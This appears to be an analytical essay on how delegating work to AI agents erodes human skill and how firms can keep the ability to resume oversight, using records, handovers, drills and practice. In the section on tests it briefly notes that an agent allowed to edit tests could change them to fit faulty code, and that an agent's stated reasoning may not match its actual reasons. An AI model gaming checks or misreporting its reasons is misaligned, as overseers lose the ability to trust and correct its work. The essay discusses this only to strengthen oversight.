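Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability (K). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. They put the tipping point at about K = 0.85, where the curve is steepest. From benchmark and exam scores, they estimate that GPT-4 reached K = 0.86 in March 2023.

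Even if the tipping point is real, it is a level of AI capability, not a length of absence. For an engineer who has delegated everything, D = 1 and the upper equation reduces to dH/dt = −βH. Her capability declines smoothly, by the same proportion each month, so the model has no point at which another week away suddenly makes her return much harder.

The simulations also tested requiring people to do some tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, requiring this for 20% of tasks raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. That is 92% more capability, as Park and colleagues report, but still less than a third of full capability. People had to do 40% of tasks without AI to get above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Caosun and Aral's law predicts a smaller benefit from the same amount of practice. Doing a fifth of the work unaided would keep skill from falling below 20%, which would lower the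 23-month ceiling only to about 21 months.

### The evidence for the tipping point

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to studies of school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. For each they took one decline over one period and calculated

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

The Polish doctors' relative fall of 21% in 12 weeks gives a decay rate of about 0.02 a week. A curve with one adjustable number can fit any single result of this kind, so the fit doesn't test the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has "zero degrees of freedom". A more serious problem is that the formula describes plain exponential decay, with no learning and no tipping point, so it would fit equally well if no tipping point existed.

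They also attribute a roughly 25-fold range in forgetting rates to real differences between skills, but the lowest rate, 0.002, is per month and the highest, 0.047, is per 90-minute session. When expressed per month, the rate for colonoscopy is more than 40 times the rate for flying. Neither rate reliably measures forgetting, since the pilots took their test only once and the later Norwegian trial found no significant loss among doctors.

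In their main test, Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 mathematics results from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The results came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and each country's internet adoption served as its level of delegation. With three adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Two simpler kinds of curve fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters, and the model did better than both on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

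That is a respectable result for a compact description of the scores, but internet access is a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate, and schools changed in many other ways over those two decades. Park and colleagues point out that the average score was already falling before the COVID-19 pandemic, from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. But it then fell to 472 by 2022, so 17 of the 28 points were lost in the interval that included school closures. The researchers also treated internet adoption as an outside input to the upper equation. This leaves out the feedback between capability and delegation that produces the tipping point, so we cannot tell from the scores whether that feedback exists.

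Calculators give a reason to be cautious about blaming tools for falling scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Park and colleagues also consider calculators safe, because they replace only a narrow range of thinking. But when PISA scores fell less than their model predicted, Park and colleagues counted this as support too, reasoning that the tools in question must have been in the safe range. Their theory needs a sharper test, because it can explain both a large fall and a small one. They ask readers to treat the tipping point as a hypothesis until long-term studies have tested it.

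### Checking the claim of irreversibility

Park and colleagues' boldest claim is that lost capability is practically impossible to regain. They estimate the recovery time as about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 time units when α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. They define recovery as climbing from nothing to half of full capability with the AI removed. They conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

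Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With the AI removed, D = 0 and the upper equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving it for a person who starts from nothing and climbs to capability h gives

recovery time = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / [α(1 + ε)]

For h = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, recovery takes about 6.75/α. At α = 0.05 this is 135 units, of which regaining the first tenth of capability takes 50. Reaching h = 0.5 takes about 92. The estimate of 2,000 assumes that learning stays at its slow initial speed, but in the equation each gain makes the next one faster. A sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives recovery times of 28 to 78 units, which also contradicts the estimate of 2,000.

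Recovery in the model isn't much slower than loss. At the paper's baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, full delegation reduces capability from 1 to 0.1 in 77 units of time, and recovering from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 85.

A lower learning rate can make recovery take centuries. The fit to the school scores gives α = 0.013 a year, which puts the recovery time, 6.75/α, at about 520 years. But the same fit gives a forgetting rate of 0.004 a year, so a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of capability, leaving very little to recover. No single set of the paper's numbers supports both parts of the claim that a decade of delegation takes centuries to recover from.

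The trap in the model exists only while people keep delegating. With H near zero and a capable AI available, the lower equation pushes D back towards 1, where no learning takes place. The equations predict that the billing firm's engineer will recover if the firm tells her to do the work herself and keeps to that decision, but not if she may hand back whatever the agent does better.

### When people choose how much to delegate

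A second model, from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), makes this dependence on choice explicit. It also tracks a person's skill and how much she delegates. Her skill grows with practice and decays without it. She delegates more when AI does better than she does working alone, and less when it does worse.

They first hold delegation fixed at a level p. Skill then settles at a single value, wherever it started:

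long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Δ measures how strongly skill decays through disuse. If the share of work delegated stays fixed, there is no tipping point. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates half the work ends up with a third of full skill. Someone who delegates nothing eventually regains full skill, provided she has kept any.

When delegation responds to results, the model leads to either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation, depending on which side of a boundary a person starts. In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, the AI has a skill of 0.5. A person who also starts at 0.5 becomes fully skilled if she initially delegates less than a third of her work, and fully dependent if she delegates more. Two engineers with almost the same habits who start on opposite sides of that boundary would diverge in skill and delegation for years.

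Caosun and Aral find the same kind of split when AI helps less skilled workers most. In one of their examples, potential skill is 5 and the dividing line is about 1.67. Workers below the line use AI heavily, lose skill and then use AI even more, while those above the line use AI less and improve. Small differences in incentives can move the line, so a worker who would otherwise have recovered may end up below it if their manager cares mainly about the next three years.

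The danger for the billing engineer comes after she returns. In her first week back, she makes mistakes the agent would have avoided, and a customer complains. The quickest remedy is to give the difficult cases back to the agent, but then she gets too little practice to improve. A better agent makes this remedy more tempting. Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI's skill rises, the boundary shifts so that more starting positions lead to dependence, and that nearly all of them do as the AI approaches perfection.

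The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three assume that people delegate more as their own relative performance falls. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as stylised and use made-up data to illustrate how to fit it. They say it would count against the model if a person's estimated side of the boundary did not predict her later unaided performance, or if early reliance on AI had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled.

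### The surrender threshold

Margondai and colleagues propose a "surrender threshold" in accumulated delegation, which is closer to a threshold in time. A person's unaided performance holds up fairly well until this point, then drops sharply. Past the threshold, she also takes longer to resume the work, tolerates uncertainty less and becomes reluctant to give up the AI. Plotted against the amount delegated, her performance would follow a reversed S, flat at first, then falling steeply, then flat again.

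The paper that proposes the surrender threshold cites Park and colleagues' tipping point as consistent with it. But their tipping point concerns how capable the AI is, while the surrender threshold concerns how much a person has delegated, so evidence for either would not establish the other. Nobody has yet tested the surrender threshold.

Margondai and colleagues propose to compare the surrender threshold with gradual, roughly linear decay, and say that a strictly linear decline would refute it. A fairer comparison is with the exponential curve, which most of the models above use and which is steepest at the start. With k = 0.1, an engineer loses 26 percentage points of skill in her first three months away but only 8 between the twelfth and fifteenth months. The surrender threshold predicts a small loss in the early months and a large one later. The two curves imply opposite advice about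 short absences, and measurements from the first few months would help distinguish them.

The threshold may differ from person to person, depending on expertise and motivation. If one engineer's performance collapses after four months and another's after fourteen, the average for a large group may still fall smoothly. Margondai and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the same people repeatedly and look for a sudden drop in each person's results.

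Repeated testing can distort the results because each unaided test is also practice. An engineer who has to trace ten faults by hand every month may keep the skill whose loss the researchers hope to observe. Testing each person only once avoids this problem but cannot show whether that person's skill dropped suddenly. A study could test some people often and others only at the end, then use the difference between the groups to estimate how much skill the tests had preserved.

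### Jumps when people leave

A colleague's departure is the clearest example of how resuming oversight can suddenly become harder. The day after the bookkeeper leaves, the engineer may need a week of searching through old emails to answer a question she could have answered at once, even though the engineer has been away barely longer than before.

Suppose two people know the reasons behind the billing rules, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both have gone is about 4% after two years and 17% after five. Averaged over many firms, the cost of losing such colleagues would rise smoothly, but at each firm it would jump when the last of them left. The retention rates from shipyards and aircraft factories are uncertain, and they are also averages of this kind, so a firm could not use them to predict when its last expert would resign.

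A firm can also head towards such a jump for years without noticing. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the model, juniors become senior only by practising on tasks the AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these as the AI improves. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it first has fewer senior staff than it needs. The loss then grows to 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on an adoption curve that Catrinescu assumed, so they are not forecasts. But the order of events is plausible, because a firm that still has enough experts can overlook a shortage of successors until those experts retire.

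### How the parts combine

The next table applies the earlier assumptions to one engineer at the billing firm. It assumes that the agent pauses when she returns, that the system grows by 2% a month, and that she relearns her skills five times as fast as Caosun and Aral's law allows.

| Time away | Days to learn the system | Months of practice to regain 90% of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 0 |
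| 3 months | 36 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 76 | 3.9 |
| 24 months | 97 | 4.4 |

She can do some of the practice while studying the system, so adding the two columns would overstate the total. Both columns rise quickly in the first months and more slowly afterwards. If the system stopped growing, the first column would stay at 60 days from the fifth month on.

Regaining awareness of the current situation would add little to these differences, because the engineer, like a driver, loses track of the latest events almost at once. The days she spends learning the system already include most of the work of interpreting those events. Each departure would raise the cost abruptly on the day it happened.

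In general, the cost therefore most likely rises early and then flattens, with a continuing slow rise if the system grows and occasional jumps when knowledgeable people leave. It would rise steadily without limit only if the engineer had to reconstruct the entire history or the system grew without limit. The cost could also become infinite if she insisted on reading every change while an agent produced them faster than she could read.

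### Data that would decide

Caosun and Aral suggest two ways to observe the loss of skill. One is to compare people's performance during AI outages with their earlier performance or with that of colleagues who rely on AI less. The other is to randomly assign different levels of AI use within a firm and measure unaided performance at the start and every six months. Both would help estimate k, but neither would separate lost skill from outdated knowledge of a changing system.

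A more direct test would hand comparable domains to agents for randomly assigned periods of 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The people who used to run each domain would then return and study it until they could find an agreed share of planted faults. Researchers would record the hours they needed, how many consequential decisions the agent had made, how much the system had grown and which colleagues had left.

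Two additions would make the results more informative. Each returning person could also search for faults in a copy of the system saved when she left. Difficulty with the saved copy would point to forgetting or lost skill, and any extra difficulty with the current version would come mostly from the agent's changes. Skilled newcomers could also study the current version. Their times would show how long it takes to start from scratch, and so where the curve for returning owners should flatten.

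If people needed about as many hours to resume oversight after 24 months as after 12, the time needed would have levelled off. If the hours followed the number of decisions more closely than the number of months, unread changes would be the main cause. To test for a trap, the firm could let half of the returning staff decide how much work to give back to the agent and require the other half to keep doing the work themselves. The models with two possible end states predict that some people in the first group would become dependent again while the second group recovered.

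## Records and agent behaviour that make return cheaper

In the invented billing example, an engineer who has been away for a month can absorb 50 of the agent's changes a day, and she would need 60 days to study the system afresh. Good records could help her absorb more changes a day and study the system in less time. An agent that makes fewer or simpler changes would also leave her less to absorb. These measures mainly make it easier to regain knowledge of the system and awareness of the current situation. They cannot restore her skill at tracing faults, and they make up for a departed colleague only to the extent that someone recorded what that colleague knew.

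### Why a complete log is not enough

If the firm logs everything the agent does, an engineer who reads the log of actions when she returns can see which files the agent changed and when, but not why or which alternatives it rejected. The agent's reasoning text may give a reason, though not always the one that led to the action. Mitchell and colleagues describe the full stream of plans, tool choices and messages as dense, lengthy and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

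The log is still valuable as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's summaries with its raw action log to find where they differ. The engineer therefore needs records short enough to read in a day or two, with links to the log entries and outside documents that could prove the records wrong.

### Decision records

A decision record is a short note about one choice. Storey recommends a form that software architects already use, which states what they decided, why, and which options they rejected. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues also want the record to describe the problem the change solves and the unusual cases it may handle badly. Such a record makes system knowledge easier to regain, especially the reasons that the code doesn't contain.

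Suppose the agent changes how long the billing system waits before it suspends an account. A poor record might read:

> 12 March. Improved the suspension logic to handle failed payments more reliably. Added a grace period for affected accounts. All tests pass.

A good record of the same decision might read:

- Decision, 12 March: wait ten days instead of three before suspending an account after a failed payment through the second provider.
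- Reason: this provider can take a week to report that a refused payment has since gone through. In February, the system suspended 14 customers who had paid.
- Evidence: the provider's February settlement file and the customers' complaints.
- Rejected: ten days for every account, because it would delay the collection of real debts; daily reports from the provider, because they cost extra.
- Uncertain: whether the contract obliges the provider to report within a week.
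- Approval: none, because the change was within the agent's limits.
- Reconsider if: the provider starts to report faster.
- To undo: set the period back to three days. The change altered no stored data.

From the poor record, the engineer learns that something about suspensions changed, but not which accounts the change affects or whether she can safely remove it. With the good record, she can look up the 14 customers in the settlement file. If the file shows that they never paid, she can show that the agent was wrong using evidence it did not write. Without the line on evidence, the longer record would be more persuasive than the short one but not much easier to check.

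Too many good records would make the important ones hard to find. An agent that makes 20 changes a day makes 1,800 in three months, and at about 130 words each, their records would total 234,000 words. If the agent wrote full records only for the one change in twenty that alters what customers experience or how the parts of the system fit together, the person resuming oversight would have 90 to read, which takes about an hour.

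Decision records also miss any choice that the agent didn't treat as a choice, such as sending refunds in small batches.

### Descriptions, known weaknesses and tests

An up-to-date description of the system's main parts and how they interact helps an engineer relearn the system faster. But it starts to go out of date as soon as the agent makes another change. An outdated description can be worse than none, because the engineer may plan a repair around a part that no longer exists.

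The agent can regenerate a description of the system from the code every night, but it can't recover the reasons behind the design that way. Decision records can preserve those reasons, but they go stale when decisions change. If the agent reverses a March decision in May, the March record is still accurate as history, but it will mislead anyone who reads it without the May record. Each new record should therefore link to the one it replaces.

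*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) covers 31 papers and concludes that AI-generated documentation can match or surpass human-written documentation, despite occasional inaccuracies. However, 25 of the papers used laboratory studies, and the research on documentation relied heavily on students. These results are weak evidence about the quality of AI-generated descriptions of a whole domain that an agent has been changing for months.

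A list of known weaknesses helps the engineer decide where to look first. For example, it might include a fault that sometimes causes wrong charges when a customer changes currency mid-month. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggests a map of "blast zones", the parts of a codebase that are in bad condition and that nobody fully understands, but this method is untested. An agent also cannot list a fault it has never detected, and a reader may assume that everything not listed works.

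Tests can record what a firm intends as well as check how its system behaves. A test that requires the waiting period to equal ten days only repeats the code, whereas "the system never suspends a customer who has paid" records what the firm wants. Storey recommends the second kind because a failure may show that the system no longer serves its purpose. Outdated tests are easier to notice than outdated documents because a computer can run the tests after every change. But an agent with permission to edit the tests can change them to fit faulty code. A firm could prevent this by letting only people change the tests that record intent.

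### Experiments with decision lists and project maps

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental assistant that combines decisions and tests. Aporia asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, keeps the answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each answer. In the paper's example, a programmer is building software for reviewing conference papers, and Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers. He might not have noticed that decision in a long written plan.

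Fourteen programmers added features to an existing codebase, using both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent. Their understanding of the program matched the code more closely when they used Aporia. In earlier trials, too many questions at once had overwhelmed people, so the final version showed five at a time. The experiment tested people who had just made the decisions, so someone who reads the list of decisions three months later may gain less. An agent that needs its owner to answer design questions also cannot run a domain alone for long. To do that, it would have to make the decisions itself and only record them.

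A map of the project can also present this kind of knowledge. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, built one that shows up to eight main parts of a program by what they do, with arrows for how they interact. It updates as the agent works and highlights the parts that have just changed. The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the map and a chat window or the chat window alone. Everyone completed three tasks, each building on the one before, and was then tested on their understanding of the project.

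Both groups finished every task and had similar main scores on the test. Those with the map showed a better understanding of how the parts related, which matters when predicting what a repair will affect. They also reported higher mental demand but lower effort, and trusted the agent less. With eight people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. A language model drew the map, so the map could contain the same kinds of mistake as any other AI summary. Participants used conventional development tools to verify the agent's work.

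### How hospitals hand over patients

Hospitals have studied handovers more rigorously than software firms have. When a doctor's shift ends, a colleague takes over patients whose condition may have changed during the day. I-PASS is a structured format for the handover conversation and its written notes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points.

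Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The trainees attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour simulation, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the change and six months after, at the same time of year. Research nurses searched for possible errors, and two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

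| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient. The rate of unpreventable harm, which better handovers should not affect, hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the second group of patients was simply healthier.

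The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements during the same year may have contributed to the fall in errors. The nurses also knew which period they were examining. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and without the site that improved most, the overall fall would have been about 17%. The programme combined a format with training, feedback and a publicity campaign, and the study cannot show how much each contributed.

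Later evidence mostly supports I-PASS. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by AHRQ, a US government health research agency, found moderate-certainty evidence from ten studies that I-PASS improves patient outcomes. Only two of the ten were randomised, and nearly all the studies in the review took place in teaching hospitals. A randomised trial of a similar programme in intensive care, summarised in PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, found that staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but found no link with shorter stays, less time on a ventilator or fewer patients needing a breathing tube again.

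I-PASS mainly conveys awareness of the current situation. The incoming doctor already knows medicine and can examine the patient, whose body works the same way it did yesterday. AHRQ distinguishes handovers within a unit at the end of a shift from transfers to another unit, where a new team takes over. A return after three months is more like a transfer, and *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* notes that there is less direct evidence about transfers from emergency departments to wards.

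### How programmers resume interrupted work

People take time to resume their own work after even a short break. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, treating any break of 15 minutes or more as the end of a session. They measured the time from a programmer's return to the first edit. Among sessions that included any editing, the first edit came within a minute in only 10% and after more than half an hour in about 30%. Programmers probably spent some of that delay debugging rather than trying to remember their work.

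The twelve programmers who provided more detailed data made their first edit without looking elsewhere in the code in only 7.5% of sessions. In about another 10%, they looked at other parts before returning to the piece they had last edited, but in most sessions they started somewhere else.

These programmers were usually returning to work they had left recently, so their delays are weak evidence of how long it takes to return after months of an agent's changes. The experiments that Parnin and Rugaber review are more useful because they indicate what helps people resume. People restart sooner if they can still see cues from before the interruption. In one experiment, moving the mouse pointer away from the last button was enough to slow them down. People also resume more easily if they stopped after finishing a subtask, because they have less half-done work to remember. Written notes help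 too. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) found that the 371 programmers surveyed relied heavily on them. But people who write notes may remember less of the surrounding context than people who make mental ones.

An agent could make it easier for an engineer to resume oversight by finishing its current subtask before it hands over. It could also show her the system as she left it beside the system as it is now, so that what she remembers can cue her and she can see where it is out of date.

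### What an agent should hand over

The hospital format and the research on interruptions suggest that a handover from an agent to a person should contain:

- what needs attention first, and by when, such as sixty failed payments that will lead to suspensions on Friday
- the present state of the domain, and the few decisions since the person left that changed how it behaves
- unfinished work, where it stopped and whether the person can safely leave it there
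- what may go wrong next, and what to do if it does
- the agent's assumptions and uncertainties, with the outside records that could contradict its account
- how to stop further changes and undo recent ones, and whom to contact at the bank or the payment provider.

An I-PASS handoff ends with the incoming doctor repeating the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct misunderstandings. If the engineer repeats the main points to the billing agent and it corrects her, this shows only that she has understood the agent's account, which may itself be wrong. Before she approves anything, she should also check at least one important statement against a bank record or a customer's contract.

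The agent should keep this document up to date throughout the delegation and store a copy outside its own system. The firm may need the document because the agent has broken down or its supplier has withdrawn it, and by then the agent cannot write one.

### How the agent works during the delegation

Engineers have less to learn when an agent keeps a familiar design, as the port of Bun to a new language illustrated. The firm could let the agent change the inside of each part freely but require approval before it rearranges the parts. This protects the knowledge people retain longest. It could also preserve a design that no longer suits the business, so the firm would sometimes have to approve a new one and have its engineers learn it.

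The size of changes also matters. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues never generates more code than they can review in one sitting, and another notes that small, self-contained changes are easier to understand and reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all of its changes together. Together, these suggestions favour batches that have a single purpose and can be reviewed in one sitting. The engineer could then judge 15 related edits as one change. But an unrelated edit could slip into a batch and get less scrutiny than it would on its own.

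A slower agent leaves a smaller backlog. If the billing agent made 5 changes a day instead of 20, the engineer would need 3 days of reading instead of 12 after a month away. The firm would wait longer for improvements, though, and an agent with a daily limit might pack more into each change. A limit makes most sense for decisions that alter what the system does, because corrections that leave its behaviour alone add little to the work of resuming oversight.

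Making an agent's steps reversible reduces the risk of resuming oversight more than it reduces the work. An engineer who can restore last month's suspension rule can stop harm before she understands its cause. But some actions, such as sending an invoice, can't be undone, and undoing a change from March may break an April change that depends on it. An agent would therefore need to test its reversals regularly, as a careful firm tests its backups.

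Early warning gives people time to catch up before they have to decide. An agent can warn its owner months ahead that a contract will expire or a new tax rule will take effect. It can also report that its own results are becoming less certain. It cannot warn anyone about mistakes it hasn't noticed, so outside checks have to catch those.

A pause keeps the backlog from growing while the engineer reads. In the earlier example, this saved her eight days after a month away. A firm that has to bill customers cannot stop all work for that long, but it can freeze the rules and let the agent keep sending invoices under them. The freeze would need an exception for urgent security repairs.

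### Measures that developers can build in

Mitchell and colleagues list many more ways to support overseers. Some are the deploying organisation's job, while others depend at least partly on how developers build the agent and its interface.

| Measure | How it works | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | Rules set out what the agent may do without approval | Nobody foresaw the harmful action |
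| Action gating | The agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step | People approve out of habit |
| Pre-commitment | The person records a view before seeing the agent's | The person no longer knows enough to have one |
| Reasoning probes | The interface asks which assumption an approval rests on | People give stock answers |
| Automated pre-checks | Software verifies properties that need no judgement | It misses properties that nobody specified |
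| Canaries | Someone plants known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Monitoring of reviews | Software notices when reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work | Reviewers linger to look careful |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that the last kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. People may also behave differently once they know what the employer measures.

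Most of these measures need somebody to be present during the work. They can limit how quickly oversight becomes harder to resume where people still review the agent's work, but they do little where nobody answers its prompts. When the engineer returns, the firm could use pre-commitment by asking her to write down what she expects each important rule to do before she reads the agent's description. Differences between the two would show her which parts of her knowledge are out of date.

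The best evidence is for making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and two colleagues in which such designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. People found that these designs took more effort and liked them less. The experiment measured reliance within a session, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that any intervention prevents long-term loss of competence.

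### False confidence and slower agents

There is some evidence that these records can make people feel informed without informing them. The reviewers who saw green ticks beside an agent's claims became more confident in wrong answers. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can substitute "the appearance of understanding for the real thing" and make cognitive debt harder to detect. Similarly, *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* cautions that the effect of a hospital handover tool depends partly on whether staff use it to communicate uncertainty or merely complete a form.

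Mitchell and colleagues also question whether better explanations and logs can solve the problem of oversight, because people need the same judgement to use explanations that heavy use of AI erodes, and they rarely examine each detail. For example, a decision record cannot help an engineer who no longer knows what a settlement file should look like.

But records don't have to increase trust. The developers who used the project map trusted the agent less than those who only had the chat window. The study was small, and lower trust does not necessarily mean better judgement, but the result is evidence against the idea that more information always makes people complacent. The objection applies most to fluent summaries that give the reader nothing to check, and less to records that point to outside evidence and state what the agent does not know.

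Keeping records barely slows an agent, which can write 130 words in seconds. The records may even save time later, because the agent's next session or its replacement also needs the reasons behind earlier decisions. Approvals and limits on pace slow the work much more, since an agent that has to ask before every change can't continue overnight until someone replies. A sensible compromise is to require records for every important decision and approval only for steps that are risky or hard to reverse. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues name authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations as work that needs particularly strong human ownership.

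### Responsibility and proof of capacity

A handover also raises the question of who is responsible for the outcome. Margondai and colleagues propose a "recovery mechanism", which a person activates when she wants to take control. The AI stops supplying information, she has a quiet period to think for herself, and she then receives full authority over the decision. She becomes responsible for the outcome only once she has shown that she can exercise control again. Until then, she shares responsibility with the system's developers, the organisation that deployed it and those who authorised its use.

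The condition is meant to protect people like the billing engineer. Suppose she returns on Monday, and on Tuesday the system overcharges 300 customers because of a rule the agent wrote in March. If she became fully responsible the moment she logged in, the firm could blame her for a fault she had no realistic chance of finding. Margondai and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which someone nominally in control takes the blame for a system that nobody could expect them to govern.

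The proposal by Margondai and colleagues works better for blame than for authority. The engineer must be able to stop the agent on Monday whether or not she has shown the capacity their rule requires, and somebody has to decide about Friday's invoices even if no one at the firm yet qualifies. A quiet period would not teach her the March rule either. A firm might also never test its staff, to keep responsibility spread among several parties. The proposal leaves open how to measure the required capacity.

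### A re-entry drill

A firm could measure it with a regular drill that times how long an outsider takes to find a planted fault:

1. Someone who does not run the agent makes a private copy of the domain and plants a fault in it that outside evidence can expose, such as a double charge for resellers.
2. An outsider, who has the right skills but has never worked on this domain, receives the copy, the logs, the agent's records and the relevant bank statements and contracts.
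3. The outsider looks for faults without help from the agent that runs the domain.
4. The clock stops when the outsider identifies the planted fault, proves it with evidence other than the agent's account and proposes a repair that works.
5. The firm notes the hours, the number of false alarms and any fault still hidden after a fixed limit, such as 40 hours.

An outsider has no memories of the domain, so an outsider's test result depends mainly on the system, its records and the difficulty of the fault. The result estimates how hard it would be to resume oversight if everyone who knew the work had left. The firm should also test the engineer who would actually return. She may be faster because she remembers the design, or slower because she trusts an outdated memory.

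Having the outsider add a working feature would not be enough to show that they understand the system. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, found that success at a task does not reliably demonstrate comprehension. Balepur and colleagues found that novices using a coding agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. The comprehension questions in that study suggest a useful addition to the drill. After finding the fault, the outsider could predict what a particular change would do, and the firm could then make the change in the copy to check the prediction.

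Suppose three outsiders take 6, 9 and 14 hours to find a fault in March. In June, three others look for a different fault. Two take 11 and 19 hours, and the third has not found it after 40. The median has risen from 9 hours to 19, which suggests that oversight is becoming harder to resume, although the June fault may have been harder to find. The firm could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same faults in saved copies from both months and giving each month's copies to different people.

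The drill could also show whether that firm's own records give reviewers false confidence. Half of the outsiders would receive the agent's decision records and descriptions, and the other half only the code, logs and outside documents. Before learning what the faults were, each would state how sure they were that they had found every serious one. If the group with the records found faults sooner, the records would be making it easier to resume oversight. If that group missed more faults and felt surer of having found them all, the firm would do better to rewrite the records than to add to them.

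## Regular practice, and when the ability to return is worth its price

A drill measures how hard it would be to resume oversight, and regular practice can stop it from getting harder. Like an insurance premium, practice is a regular expense that limits a loss the firm may never suffer. If the billing engineer does some of the agent's work herself for two days a month, the firm gives up whatever else she would have done on those days, but she can take over sooner and with fewer mistakes if the agent later fails.

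The benefit depends on what she practises. Textbook exercises would maintain her skill at tracing faults but teach her nothing about the rule the agent changed in March. Working through real failed payments would maintain both her skill and her knowledge of the system. She could do this on a copy of the system, so that her mistakes would not affect customers, and then compare her results with the agent's.

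### Ten minutes of manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short spell of manual work makes people better monitors afterwards. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine readings, and they had to notice when it failed. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so, and the comparison groups never did.

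All the groups were poor at detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual work probably renewed people's attention or reminded them what normal readings looked like.

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the benefit. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave students five-minute turns at manual control, about 20 minutes apart. They detected more malfunctions during those turns, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) returned a monitoring task to four groups halfway through,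 left it automated for a fifth, and found no significant effect. Mouloua, one of the original researchers, supervised Jones's work and co-wrote the 2013 paper, so these results did not come from a sceptical rival laboratory.

All three experiments measured monitoring over a few hours at most. They provide some evidence that brief manual work can improve a monitor's attention, but they cannot show how much practice would preserve an engineer's ability to resume oversight after a year.

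### Hand flying on ordinary flights

Airlines have more experience of maintaining skills while using automation. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding advice from the US aviation regulator, notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. It encourages airlines to let them occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. It says the captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, crew's experience and aircraft's condition.

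The advice covers mental work too. Pilots can practise with different combinations of aids switched off, including the flight director. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard simulator exercises by heart, so passing them may not show true skill. An engineer who traces the same practice fault every month would have the same problem. The FAA recommends some unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids.

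The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This suggests it knew of no well-supported figure. It also says airlines should have a policy for regaining proficiency after short and long absences.

European guidance is more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also recommends practice but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may fly by hand with passengers on board, monitor flight data for any loss of precision, and weigh that loss against the benefits. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

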